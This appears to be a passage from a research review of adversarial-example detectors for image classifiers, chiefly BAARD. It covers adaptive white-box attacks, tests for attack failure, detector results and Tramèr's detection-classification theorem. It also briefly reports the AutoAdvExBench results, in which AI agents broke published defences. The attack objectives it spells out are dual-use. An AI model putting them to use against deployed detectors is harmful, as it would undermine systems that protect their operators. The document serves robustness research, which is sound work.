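All of the white-box results also come from this one method. Chang and colleagues point out that similar attacks had worked on other detectors with several loss terms, such as Odds, and treat the attack's failure against BAARD as a sign that BAARD is strong. Tramèr and colleagues describe this reasoning as a common mistake. They examined thirteen defences and bypassed every one, although nearly all had passed an adaptive test by their own designers. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

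### What the AUC leaves out

Even if the attack were as strong as possible, a defender couldn't determine from the published curves how many attacks get through. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, an AUC of 79.1% accompanied a bypass rate of 57.2%, and an AUC of 64.5% accompanied a bypass rate of 95.6%. White-box attacks are especially likely to produce such results, because the attacker can aim for a score just below the threshold and has no reason to go lower.

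Even with the separate curve for the classifier's accuracy, readers can't tell what share of attacked images both fools the classifier and passes the detector. If the classifier labels half of the attacked images correctly and the detector rejects 60% of all attacked images, that share could be anything from 0% to 40%.

### Testing the attack itself

When an attack fails, either the defence is robust or the attack is weak. In 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to tell the two apart by planting adversarial examples and checking whether the attack can find them. For a detector, the test works as follows:

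1. Take a clean image and make two groups of altered copies, one well inside the budget and one exactly at its limit. Redraw the second group until the detector accepts every copy in it.
2. Keep the network's inner layers, but train a new last layer that separates the two groups perfectly.
3. Run the attack on the clean image. Every copy in the second group now has a different label from the clean image and passes the detector, so the attack has something to find.
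4. Repeat this for many images. The attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of them and does much better than random guessing.

An attack that ignores the detector could still pass the test if the detector rarely rejects anything in this new setting. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the detector rejects the planted copies and the attack has to find an input that triggers a rejection. A proper white-box attack should pass both tests.

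The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the test. In one of them, the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed a mistake in the attack's code and ran it for more steps, it found all of them, and the real defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to at most 1%. The other two evaluations passed although they were also flawed, so passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it.

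BAARD would need its own version of the test, because its first two checks compare the input with training examples of the predicted class, and the two new classes have no training examples. The MNIST plot can serve as a rough substitute. An L∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker replace a four with a clean image of a three, which BAARD would usually accept. A working attack should therefore lower BAARD's AUC to about 50% or less at that budget. If the AUC stays high, the attack has failed to find adversarial examples that certainly exist.

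Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, instead look for signs of failure while the attack runs. Most of their six indicators are directly relevant to BAARD.

| Indicator | Sign of trouble | Where it could arise with BAARD |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation fails | The accept-or-reject decisions of the 2021 version |
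| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, within a distance of 0.001 | S3, which jumps when the neighbours change |
| Silent success | The attack finds a working example but returns a later one that fails | An image that passes BAARD halfway through the run |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for 1% or more of the total improvement | Any attack with too few steps |
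| Transfer failure | The example fools the surrogate but not the real defence | The neural network used in 2021 |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | The L∞ budget of 1 on MNIST |

Pintor and colleagues found the silent success fault in the PGD code of four popular software libraries, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Chang and colleagues based their 2021 attacks on this toolbox, so the fault may have affected their results. As with the planted examples, a run that triggers no indicator doesn't prove that the defence is robust.

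Ambra Demontis and Fabio Roli, who co-wrote BAARD, also worked on these indicators, which were published between the two BAARD papers. The 2023 paper does not report any of them.

### An independent result

Nobody seems to have published a dedicated white-box study of BAARD that reports bypass rates. The closest work is *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break published defences without human help. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce adversarial images. The benchmark covers 51 implementations from 46 papers, including the 2023 version of BAARD.

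BAARD's accuracy was 94.1% without an attack, 0% under five of the six AI set-ups and 1.3% under the sixth. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half of the original value, and by that standard BAARD was the only defence that all six set-ups broke. Even the best agent succeeded on only 21% of the defences taken from real research code.

Carlini and colleagues warn against treating any single result as a definitive break, because they may have used poor settings or simplified some of the defences. The zeros are also accuracies on attacked images, not bypass rates at a fixed FPR, so they don't show how much a carefully calibrated BAARD would let through. Still, the agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, which broke very few of the other defences. The zeros they achieved against BAARD are hard to reconcile with the claim that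 it is difficult to penetrate even in the worst case.

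## How related detectors fare under white-box attack

Detectors have a poor record against attackers who know about them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods in 2017, and Tramèr and colleagues bypassed thirteen newer defences in 2020. Several developers have also published white-box tests of their own detectors, most recently in November 2026. The results range from total failure to limited resistance.

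Some of these tests count the attacks that get through, while others count the attacked images that the system handles correctly, so a high number is bad in the first case and good in the second.

### Attacking the score itself

In the November 2026 study, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four simple detectors, each through its own score. Their PGD attack pushed an image towards a chosen wrong label and at the same time tried to make the detector's score look normal. The L∞ budget was 8/255, or 8 of the 256 brightness levels. The four detectors used:

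- the classifier's confidence, meaning its highest class probability;
- the energy, which combines the classifier's raw outputs for all classes;
- the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which ignores correlations between features;
- a logistic regression on the classifier's inner activations.

The table shows how many of the images that fooled the classifier also passed the detector. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes, with far fewer labelled images than CIFAR-10. The last two rows give the results for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector, the verifier.

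| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, L2 attack | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

Confidence and energy fail, as expected, because an attack that makes the classifier very sure of a wrong label also improves both scores. The Mahalanobis result matters more for BAARD because the two methods use similar measurements. Without correlations, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared z-scores, and BAARD's global check takes the largest z-score from a similar set. An attacker would probably need more steps to lower a maximum than a sum, because the gradient of a maximum involves only one feature at a time. But nothing suggests that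 the altered images would be much harder to find.

On CIFAR-10, the attack almost always gave adversarial images less suspicious scores than clean ones. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 0.55%, which means that a random attacked image scored as more suspicious than a random clean one in only about 1 of 180 comparisons. If a defender also rejected images that look too normal, an attacker who knew this could stop once the score reached the middle of the clean range.

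### A verifier trained on attacks against itself

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier is a second network that gives an input a higher score the less it supports the classifier's label. Its thresholds reject about 5% of clean images. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and then learns from attacks.

For a training image of a frog, one round of training goes as follows:

1. Pick a wrong label, say "ship", and run seven steps of PGD within an L∞ budget of 8/255 to find an altered frog that fools both networks.
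2. Train the verifier to label both the original and the altered image "frog", while keeping its output on the original close to the classifier's.
3. Repeat with the updated verifier, so that the next attack targets its current weaknesses.

The attack in the first step minimises

ℓ(classifier, ship) − ℓ(verifier, frog) + 0.05 · G(ship),

where ℓ is the loss for the given label. The first term is small when the classifier says "ship", and the second is very negative when the verifier no longer recognises a frog. The third is small when the classifier's inner activations resemble those for a real ship.

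To compute G, Vashagh and Razavi-Far choose up to 256 activations per class that best separate genuine members from attacks aimed at that class. They record the median and spread of each activation among clean images, which they call the class's activation signature. G grows with an image's distance from the ship signature and also depends on whether another class's signature is closer. G is much like BAARD's global check, but it uses medians instead of means. It also helps produce training attacks and is not used in the finished detector.

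Training the verifier against attacks accounts for nearly all of its resistance. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left out this training on CIFAR-10, the AUC under attack fell from 81.7% to 1.0%, and the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. These figures differ slightly from the table, which averages three runs. This makes sense because without the training, the verifier is still nearly a copy of the classifier, so an image that fools one is likely to fool the other.

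The signatures, on the other hand, made detection worse. Removing them lowered the bypass rate under PGD from 57.2% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.4% to 53.2% on SVHN. They did make the verifier more accurate on clean images, but a designer would expect a different benefit from a measure of how typical an image is of its class.

A bypass rate of 57% is a large improvement on 100%, but an attacker who can submit several altered images would still need fewer than two on average to get one through. The test also aimed each attack at one chosen label. An attacker who wants any wrong label could try all nine and keep whichever passes, so the bypass rate for an untargeted attack is probably higher. Lowering the false positive rate (FPR) lets more attacks through. At a 1% FPR, the verifier catches only 22% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, 25% on SVHN and 29% on STL-10.

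### What training on attacks gives up

The verifier is no longer attack-agnostic, because it is trained on the assumption that the attacker makes small L∞ changes. The last row of the table instead uses an L2 attack, a version of CW that also targets the verifier, with a budget of 3.0. Chang and colleagues objected to attack-trained detectors partly because such detectors may fail under another norm, and the results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN look like a clear example.

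The norm may not be the whole explanation, though, because the L2 budget also allows larger changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74. An L2 budget of 3.0 is enough to change every value by almost 14 brightness levels, while the L∞ budget allows at most 8.

This could also explain the odd result on STL-10, where the L2 attack succeeded less often than the L∞ attacks. STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels, or 27,648 values, so the same L2 budget allows an average change of less than 5 brightness levels. The verifier took about four times as long per image on STL-10 as on CIFAR-10, which suggests that Vashagh and Razavi-Far used the larger images. An L2 test with budgets matched to image size would show how much of the failure comes from the norm.

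They also report results for two L∞ attacks that the verifier hadn't seen in training, APGD and AutoAttack followed by further PGD steps. The bypass rates were within about one percentage point of those for PGD on all three data sets. This is limited evidence that the verifier generalizes, because both attacks use the same norm and budget as the training attack, and one of them finishes with PGD.

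As on CIFAR-10, the training somewhat lowers accuracy on clean images from the other datasets. The verifier labelled 93.2% of SVHN images correctly, compared with 96.1% for the classifier, and 68.3% of STL-10 images, compared with 73.4%. The thresholds still keep false alarms near 5%, but a less accurate verifier needs looser thresholds to do so, and more attacks then go undetected.

Replacing the classifier creates another problem, because a detector trained on one network's inner activations may not work on another's. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) proposes a way to reuse the detector. It takes features from four stages of the classifier, turns each stage's features into a list of 128 numbers, and links the four lists according to their similarity. A graph network then uses the linked lists to classify the input as clean or adversarial. When the classifier changes,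 the graph network stays fixed, and the defender trains only small modules that translate the new features into the form the graph network needs. The old classifier has to keep running alongside the new one, because the old classifier's features guide the translation.

GraphRectify had an AUC of 87.7% against attacks on both the classifier and the detector with an L∞ budget of 8/255, averaged over three data sets, three changes of classifier and several amounts of training data. A similar detector trained from scratch on the new classifier had 84.0%, and the old detector without adaptation had 29.9%. With only 1% of the training data, training from scratch worked better. GraphRectify's detector learned from PGD examples, so it isn't attack-agnostic either.

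These attacks appear to have been too weak. The AUC was 83.6% against FGSM, which takes a single step, but 91.2% against an APGD-style attack with 100 steps. More steps towards the same goal should make an attack harder to detect. The problem is probably the objective, which gives the classifier's loss and the detector's loss equal, fixed weights. Since the classifier's loss has no upper limit, a long attack can keep raising it at the expense of fooling the detector. The 2021 attack on BAARD had a similar flaw.

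In the November study, the same researchers' attack reduced the AUC of the logistic regression on activations to 3% on CIFAR-10, at the same budget. A graph network may be harder to fool than a logistic regression, but the gap is large enough to need a stronger test. Vashagh and Razavi-Far list stronger adaptive attacks as future work. They report an accuracy of 70.8% at a fixed threshold, but no bypass rate at a fixed FPR. If half of the test images were clean, the detector could have missed up to 58% of the attacks.

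### Resistance without attack examples

Deep Neural Rejection and its faster variant, FADER, use no attacks in training. They reject an input if no class gets a high enough score from classifiers whose support fades with distance from the training data. To attack them, Sotgiu minimises

s_true(x′) − max s_wrong(x′),

the detector's score for the true class minus its highest score for any wrong class. Because these detectors replace the network's label with their own, a single objective covers both the label and the rejection.

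The objective leaves out the rejection threshold, so the attack may miss some examples that would have worked. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. An altered image with a score of −0.9 for the true class and 0.4 for a wrong class has an objective of −1.3, and the detector rejects it. Another, with scores of 0.1 and 0.6, has an objective of −0.5, and the detector accepts it. The attack favors the first image because its objective is lower.

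A more serious obstacle is that the gradient almost vanishes far from the training data. With γ = 1, a support vector's contribution is exp(−d²) at distance d, and its slope is about a thousand times smaller at a distance of 3 than at 1. An attack that reaches this region can get stuck there, which makes the detector look robust. To avoid this, Sotgiu tries a range of step sizes at every step, each twice the last, and keeps the best. In the 2020 version of FADER, Crecchi and colleagues also computed the gradient on a copy of the detector with a smaller γ. At a distance of 3, lowering γ from 1 to 0.1 makes the slope about 330 times steeper.

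Under ordinary PGD, Deep Neural Rejection seemed to handle 100% of attacked MNIST digits and 95% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. Under Sotgiu's attack, the figures fell to 71% and 53%. On CIFAR-10, however, ordinary PGD was the stronger attack against four of the five systems he tested.

The table therefore gives the lower of the two results for each system. An image counts as handled if the system rejects it or labels it correctly. Each detector rejects 10% of clean images. ImageNet10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

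| System | MNIST, L2 of 1.5 | CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.2 | ImageNet10, L2 of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 20% | 38% | 23% |
| One layer | 60% | 43% | 41% |
| One layer, FADER | 59% | 40% | 40% |
| Three layers (Deep Neural Rejection) | 71% | 53% | 55% |
| Three layers, FADER | 62% | 40% | 55% |

Deep Neural Rejection offers some resistance at these budgets, and using three layers instead of one helps on every data set. FADER keeps most of that resistance on MNIST and ImageNet10. On CIFAR-10 it handles only two percentage points more of the attacked inputs than a network with no detector, so reducing the stored examples from about 25,000 to 1,000 substantially weakened the defense there.

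The CIFAR-10 budget is also very small, below the 0.3 that Chang and colleagues chose as BAARD's low budget. At larger budgets, the altered images move among the training examples of the wrong class, and neither detector can tell them from those examples. Sotgiu says that when the attacker knows about his defences, they help only against small changes.

He also tested a detector that checks whether an image's predicted labels contradict one another. It needs a network that predicts several labels per image and a set of logical rules relating those labels. For example, an animal with hooves and black stripes should be a zebra. If an attack changes "zebra" to "tiger" but the network still predicts hooves and black stripes, the labels break the rule. The detector measures how badly the labels violate each rule and rejects the image if the weighted total of these violations is too high.

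A white-box attacker can add this total to the objective. In one of Sotgiu's examples, an attack first changed the predicted label from albatross to ostrich, which pushed the total above the threshold. It then adjusted the other labels until the total fell below the threshold again, with no change to the image that a person would easily notice.

On a set of animal photographs, with an L2 budget of 0.5, the best network with this check handled 61% of images under the attack that took the rules into account, compared with 32% for the same network without the check. More rules helped when the attacker ignored them, but there was no clear trend when the attacker knew them, presumably because the attacker could use the extra rules too.

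The 61% is probably too optimistic as a general estimate. Only one of Sotgiu's five white-box attacks used the rules. On four of the five networks with this check, a version of APGD that ignored the rules succeeded more often than the attack that used them. One network handled 57% of images under the attack that used the rules but 48% under APGD. Extra knowledge shouldn't make an attacker less successful, so the attack that used the rules must have been poorly optimised. The obvious next test is to add the rules to APGD, which searches better and restarts from several points.

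### When the attacker has to pass two tests

BAARD uses several different checks, which are meant to be harder to pass together than one at a time. Two other detectors provide some evidence on whether they are.

BEYOND uses a second network to test both the labels and the similarity of 50 altered copies of the input. For an attack that targets the label "ship", the objective of He and colleagues has three terms:

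- the classifier's loss for "ship" on the altered image;
- the second network's average loss for "ship" on the copies;
- the average similarity between the image and its copies, with a minus sign.

The attack minimises the sum, so it covers both tests. He and colleagues argue that the gradients partly cancel, because changing the labels of the copies takes a large alteration, while keeping the copies similar to the original favours a small one.

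But a real photograph of a ship passes both tests, so the two goals are compatible. The conflict only makes it harder for this kind of search to find an image that satisfies both. He and colleagues also used Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed for detectors. Its main variant removes from each step the part that would undo progress on the other goal. On CIFAR-10 at a 5% FPR, BEYOND and the classifier handled 88.4% of attacked images at an L∞ budget of 0.01, but only 13.8% at 8/255. Even with a threshold that rejected half of all clean images, they handled 48.2% at the larger budget. Four older detectors in the same comparison handled none at 8/255 and a 5% FPR.

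BEYOND shows substantial resistance at one budget but collapses at another about three times as large. Combining two tests still helped at a budget of 16/255, where an attack aimed at either test alone could break it but an attack on both was less successful. At larger budgets, the combined attack defeated the detector completely.

More copies helped against attackers who ignored the detector, but fewer copies worked better against adaptive attacks at 8/255. He and colleagues suggest that a small set is more varied, whereas a large set contains many similar copies that give the attacker more information about each type of alteration.

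They also combined BEYOND with a classifier trained on adversarial examples, which raised the share of images handled at 8/255 from 13.8% to 94.5%. This is hard to reconcile with their AutoAttack results, where four such combinations handled only 81% to 84% of images, even though AutoAttack targets the classifier and ignores the detector. Different thresholds might explain some of the gap. Otherwise, Orthogonal-PGD was too weak against the combination, and the true figure is at most about 84%. The improvement also comes from training on attacks, so the combined system is no longer attack-agnostic.

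USAD, the batch test, also combines two statistics: the spread of the latent features and their response to random noise. Zhou and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images to fool the classifier while lowering whichever statistic the detector used. The L∞ budget was 4/255 and every image in a batch was adversarial. The table shows the share of batches detected.

| Statistic | Ordinary PGD, 10 images | Adaptive, 10 images | Adaptive, 20 images | Adaptive, 50 images |
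|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread alone | 100% | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| Response to noise alone | 49% | 39% | 71% | 91% |
| Both (USAD) | 100% | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

The spread is the better statistic against an attacker who ignores the detector, but an attacker who targets it can lower it much more easily than the other statistic. Combining the two works better than the results for each alone would suggest. If an attacker could keep both as low as the separate attacks did, and the two were independent, at least one would raise the alarm for about 50% of batches of ten. USAD detected 82%, so lowering one statistic probably makes the other harder to lower. The attack on the combination may also have been less well optimised. Zhou and colleagues' table doesn't show how many of the altered images still fooled the classifier.

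An attacker can also avoid a batch test by sending fewer adversarial images at a time. USAD missed most batches of fifty in which only a fifth of the images were adversarial, even though the attack was not designed to evade detection. An attacker who combined this dilution with the adaptive attack would presumably evade detection more often. The resistance shown in the table therefore applies to attackers who have to send many adversarial images in quick succession.

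### Partial resistance and collapse

The next table lists the results and the part of the decision rule that each attack targeted. "Passed" means an image fooled the classifier and got past the detector. "Handled" means the system rejected the image or labelled it correctly.

| Detector | What the attack targeted | Budget | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, energy, diagonal Mahalanobis | The detector's score | L∞ of 8/255 | 97% to 100% passed | Collapse |
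| Verifier | The detector's score | L∞ of 8/255 | 51% to 57% passed | Partial resistance |
| Verifier, CIFAR-10 and SVHN | The detector's score | L2 of 3.0 | About 95% passed | Collapse |
| GraphRectify | The detector's output, with a fixed weight | L∞ of 8/255 | AUC of 88% | Unclear, attack probably weak |
| Deep Neural Rejection, CIFAR-10 | The class scores but not the threshold | L2 of 0.2 | 53% handled, against 38% with no detector | Partial resistance |
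| FADER, three layers, CIFAR-10 | The class scores but not the threshold | L2 of 0.2 | 40% handled, against 38% with no detector | Almost no gain |
| Logical rules, animal photographs | The rules, in one attack out of five | L2 of 0.5 | 61% handled at best | Partial resistance, probably overstated |
| BEYOND | Both tests | L∞ of 0.01 | 88% handled | Substantial resistance |
| BEYOND | Both tests | L∞ of 8/255 | 14% handled | Collapse |
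| USAD | The combined statistic | L∞ of 4/255 | 82% of batches of ten detected | Resistance, for batches only |

At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the only systems that held up when judging single images were the verifier, BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier and, if its attacks were strong enough, GraphRectify. Each contains a network trained on attacks. The detectors fitted only on clean data either failed at that budget or showed resistance only at smaller ones. BAARD's collapse in AutoAdvExBench is consistent with this pattern, because BAARD fits its scores on clean data and uses attacks only to tune and weigh them.

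## Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Rejecting an altered image looks much easier than labelling it correctly. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn black-and-white images of a three and a four into the same uniform grey. No classifier can label that grey image correctly in both cases, but a detector can reject it. To be certain of beating the detector, the attacker needs a budget of 1, which is enough to replace the four with a real three.

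In this example, the option to reject doubles the budget that a defence can withstand. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that rejection can't do much more than double it. The proof converts any detector that is robust at a distance ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2, although the classifier may take far too long to run.

### Robust risk with and without rejection

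Take a clean input x with the correct label y. The robust risk of a classifier f at distance ε is the share of clean inputs for which

some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y.

A detector may also reject. Its robust risk with detection is the share of clean inputs for which

f(x) ≠ y, or some x′ within ε of x passes with a label other than y.

Rejecting the clean input counts as a failure, because otherwise a detector that rejected everything would have zero risk. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust risk. Both definitions describe the worst case, so a single successful altered copy counts as a failure, even if no known attack would find it.

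This definition doesn't count rejecting an altered input as an error, which can hide a serious weakness. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, tested a method called CCAT, which rejects inputs when the classifier's confidence is low. On MNIST it rejected only 1.8% of clean digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5% at an L∞ budget of 0.4. But for 99.3% of the test digits, a change of at most 0.02 could make CCAT reject the picture. An attacker could therefore stop a service that used CCAT from working by making almost invisible changes to its inputs.

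### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector has a risk of α on clean inputs and a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. Tramèr's theorem gives a classifier with a clean risk of at most α and a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the input, output its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search for any accepted input within ε/2 and output that one's label.
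3. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, suppose a clean image of a four lies at the centre of a disc of radius ε. A detector that is robust on this image labels the centre "four" and either labels each other point in the disc "four" or rejects it. The attacker moves the image to a point x′, at most halfway to the edge. The classifier searches a smaller disc of radius ε/2 around x′. This smaller disc contains the centre, so it has at least one accepted point. It lies inside the large disc, so every accepted point in it is labelled "four".

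The second of these facts is the triangle inequality. If the search finds a point x″, then

d(x, x″) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, x″) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

If the classifier takes a wrong label from x″, the detector has accepted a wrong label within ε of x. If the classifier has to guess, the detector has rejected everything within ε/2 of x′, including the clean four. The detector fails on this four in both cases, so the classifier can't fail on more inputs than the detector does. On clean inputs, the classifier copies every label the detector gives, so its clean risk is no higher than the detector's.

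Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender writes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The theorem also implies that any limit that holds for all classifiers, however slow, extends to detectors. For certain tasks, researchers have proved that a classifier with high clean accuracy must have a high robust risk at some distance ε. A detector with the same clean accuracy must then have at least that robust risk at 2ε. (Tramèr writes ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.) Adding a detector therefore does not avoid the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

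### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, one can build a detector for distance ε from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it.

Suppose an altered four x′, within ε of the original x, passes this test with the label "three". Then the classifier labels everything within ε/2 of x′ "three", including the midpoint between x and x′. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier isn't robust to changes of up to ε/2 for this four.

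Tramèr states the converse for any metric, but the proof needs the midpoint to exist. It does under L∞ and L2, but not always when distance is the number of changed pixels. For example, every accurate classifier is trivially robust to a change of half a pixel, but the detector built from it would never reject anything, so a one-pixel attack could still succeed.

The converse also has a drawback. The detector rejects clean images close to a class boundary, so its clean accuracy drops to the classifier's robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard correctly labels 93.6% of clean images, and 75.3% under attack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The converse would turn this model into a detector with a robust accuracy of about 75% at 16/255. But the detector would reject about a fifth of the clean images that the model labels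 correctly, far more than the 5% that most tests of detectors allow.

Chen and colleagues generalise the construction so that a defender can reject fewer clean images. For a budget of 16/255, the defender could reject inputs within 4/255 of a class boundary instead of 8/255, but the classifier would then have to be robust at 12/255. They also built a practical version, which uses PGD to search for a nearby input that gets a different label, and which rejects about 5% of the clean images that the classifier gets right. With an adversarially trained classifier on CIFAR-10, this version had a robust accuracy with detection of 57% at 8/255 and 22% at 16/255, under attacks that took the detector into account. This is a modest gain over rejecting low-confidence inputs, which gave 50% and 15%.

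Some classifiers make the search unnecessary. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to build networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the class scores can change as the input changes. Under L2, the label can't change within a distance of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.4, this distance is 0.35. A detector for a budget of 0.5 requires a distance of at least 0.25, so it would accept the input. With scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the distance would be 0.21, and the detector would reject the input. Any two accepted inputs with different labels are more than 0.5 apart, and checking an input takes only one pass through the network. The guarantee does not ensure that the label is correct.

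Certified results closely match the factor of two. Tramèr compares a certified classifier from 2020 with a certified detector from 2021, both on CIFAR-10. The classifier's guaranteed accuracy was 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The detector's was 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255.

### A plausibility test for published detectors

The theorem leaves open the possibility of robust detection. People recognise slightly altered images easily, so robust classifiers presumably exist. Researchers can use the theorem to translate claims about detectors into claims about classifiers, which they have tested much more thoroughly. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known, either its designers have made an unrecognised breakthrough or the attacks they tested it against were too weak. Tramèr thinks the second is usually more likely.

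Few papers report robust risk with detection, but there is a simple upper limit:

robust risk with detection ≤ false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's clean error.

For example, the detector by Raghuram and colleagues missed up to 19% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 4, with a false positive rate of up to 20% and a clean error of 5%. These rates add up to at most 44%, so its robust accuracy with detection would be at least 56%, which implies that a classifier with 56% robust accuracy exists at a budget of 2. The best classifier known to Tramèr had 10% robust accuracy at that budget, the same as a classifier that gives every image the same label.

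Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors in 2022. The table shows six that have come up in earlier sections.

| Detector | Data and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ of 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| LID | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
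| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Odds | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a robust classifier better than the best known at the time, usually by a wide margin. The exceptions were Odds and a method that analyses which pixels matter to the classifier. Adaptive attacks still beat Odds, so passing this test is little evidence that a detector is robust.

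Most of the 14 detectors had faced only fixed attacks, which Tramèr treats as an approximation of the worst case. This is a little harsh on designers who claimed only to catch attackers who don't know about the detector. If their detector fails the test, their result can still be true, but it won't carry over to informed attackers.

Robust classifiers have improved since 2022, but not enough to make the detection claims for large perturbation budgets plausible. The Mahalanobis detector's result implies 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. No CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison exceeds 75.3% even at 8/255, and a model's robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows.

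### Applying the test to BAARD

Chang and colleagues based their conclusion that BAARD is robust on white-box curves that extend to an L∞ budget of 0.3 on CIFAR-10, or about 76/255. If BAARD were fully robust at that budget, this would imply that a classifier could be robust at half that budget, about 38/255, which is almost five times the budget at which the best RobustBench model reaches 75% robust accuracy.

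If BAARD missed 5% of white-box attacks at a 5% false positive rate, and the classifier mislabelled 6% of clean images, the implied classifier would have a robust accuracy of at least 84% at 38/255. Robust accuracy normally falls quickly as the budget grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small adversarially trained network had 47% at 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. A larger network would do better, but reaching 84% at 38/255 would take a very large improvement.

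The claim already becomes hard to believe a fifth of the way along the curve, at a budget of 16/255 (0.063), where a robust accuracy with detection above 75% would imply a classifier better than the best on the leaderboard. The L2 curve on CIFAR-10 has the same problem. It runs to a budget of 4, where Raghuram and colleagues' detector implied a classifier with 56% robust accuracy, while the best known classifier had 10%.

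This comparison is only suggestive, because the curves show AUCs and an AUC is not a robust risk. Even a high AUC guarantees surprisingly little at a fixed false positive rate. The share of attacks caught is at least

1 − (1 − AUC) / FPR.

At a 5% false positive rate, an AUC of 99% guarantees that the detector catches at least 80% of the attacks in the test, but an AUC of 95% doesn't guarantee that it catches any. BAARD's curves could therefore be correct without implying a remarkable classifier, but then they don't show that BAARD is robust either.

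Changes of this size may also alter what the image shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people labelled only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, because roughly 10% no longer fitted their original label. The share is presumably much higher at 38/255, so labels that no longer fit account for part of the low robust accuracy there. But this doesn't make BAARD's result more plausible, because if a budget of 76/255 can turn some frogs into convincing ships, a strong attack should find those images and BAARD should accept them.

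A high AUC at the end of the L2 curve would suggest a weak attack, as with the L∞ curve on MNIST. The L2 curve runs to a budget of 10, and Tramèr points out that even 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class.

### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the theorem may have to search a very large number of images. With ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine brightness levels, which gives up to about 10²⁹³¹ possible images. A practical detector could therefore exist even if every equally robust classifier were too slow to use. A designer could still try to build the classifier with an approximate search such as PGD, which attackers also use. If the detector is robust, any accepted image that the search finds has the right label.

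Tramèr argues that robust classification is limited by a shortage of data, not computing power. Adversarial training can make a network label every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack, but the network does much worse on new images. The theorem's classifier uses no more training data than the detector, so its existence would be just as surprising if it were slow. This argument is somewhat weaker now that generative models can turn computing power into extra training images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* used such images and more computing power to raise the record by three percentage points in 2024.

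But the theorem's classifier spends its extra computation on each new input. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, cite a 2022 evaluation of defences that do this, in which none improved on ordinary robust classifiers under adaptive attacks. Gluch and colleagues constructed a task on which such computation provably helps, but the task relies on cryptography and allows many correct answers per question, unlike image classification.

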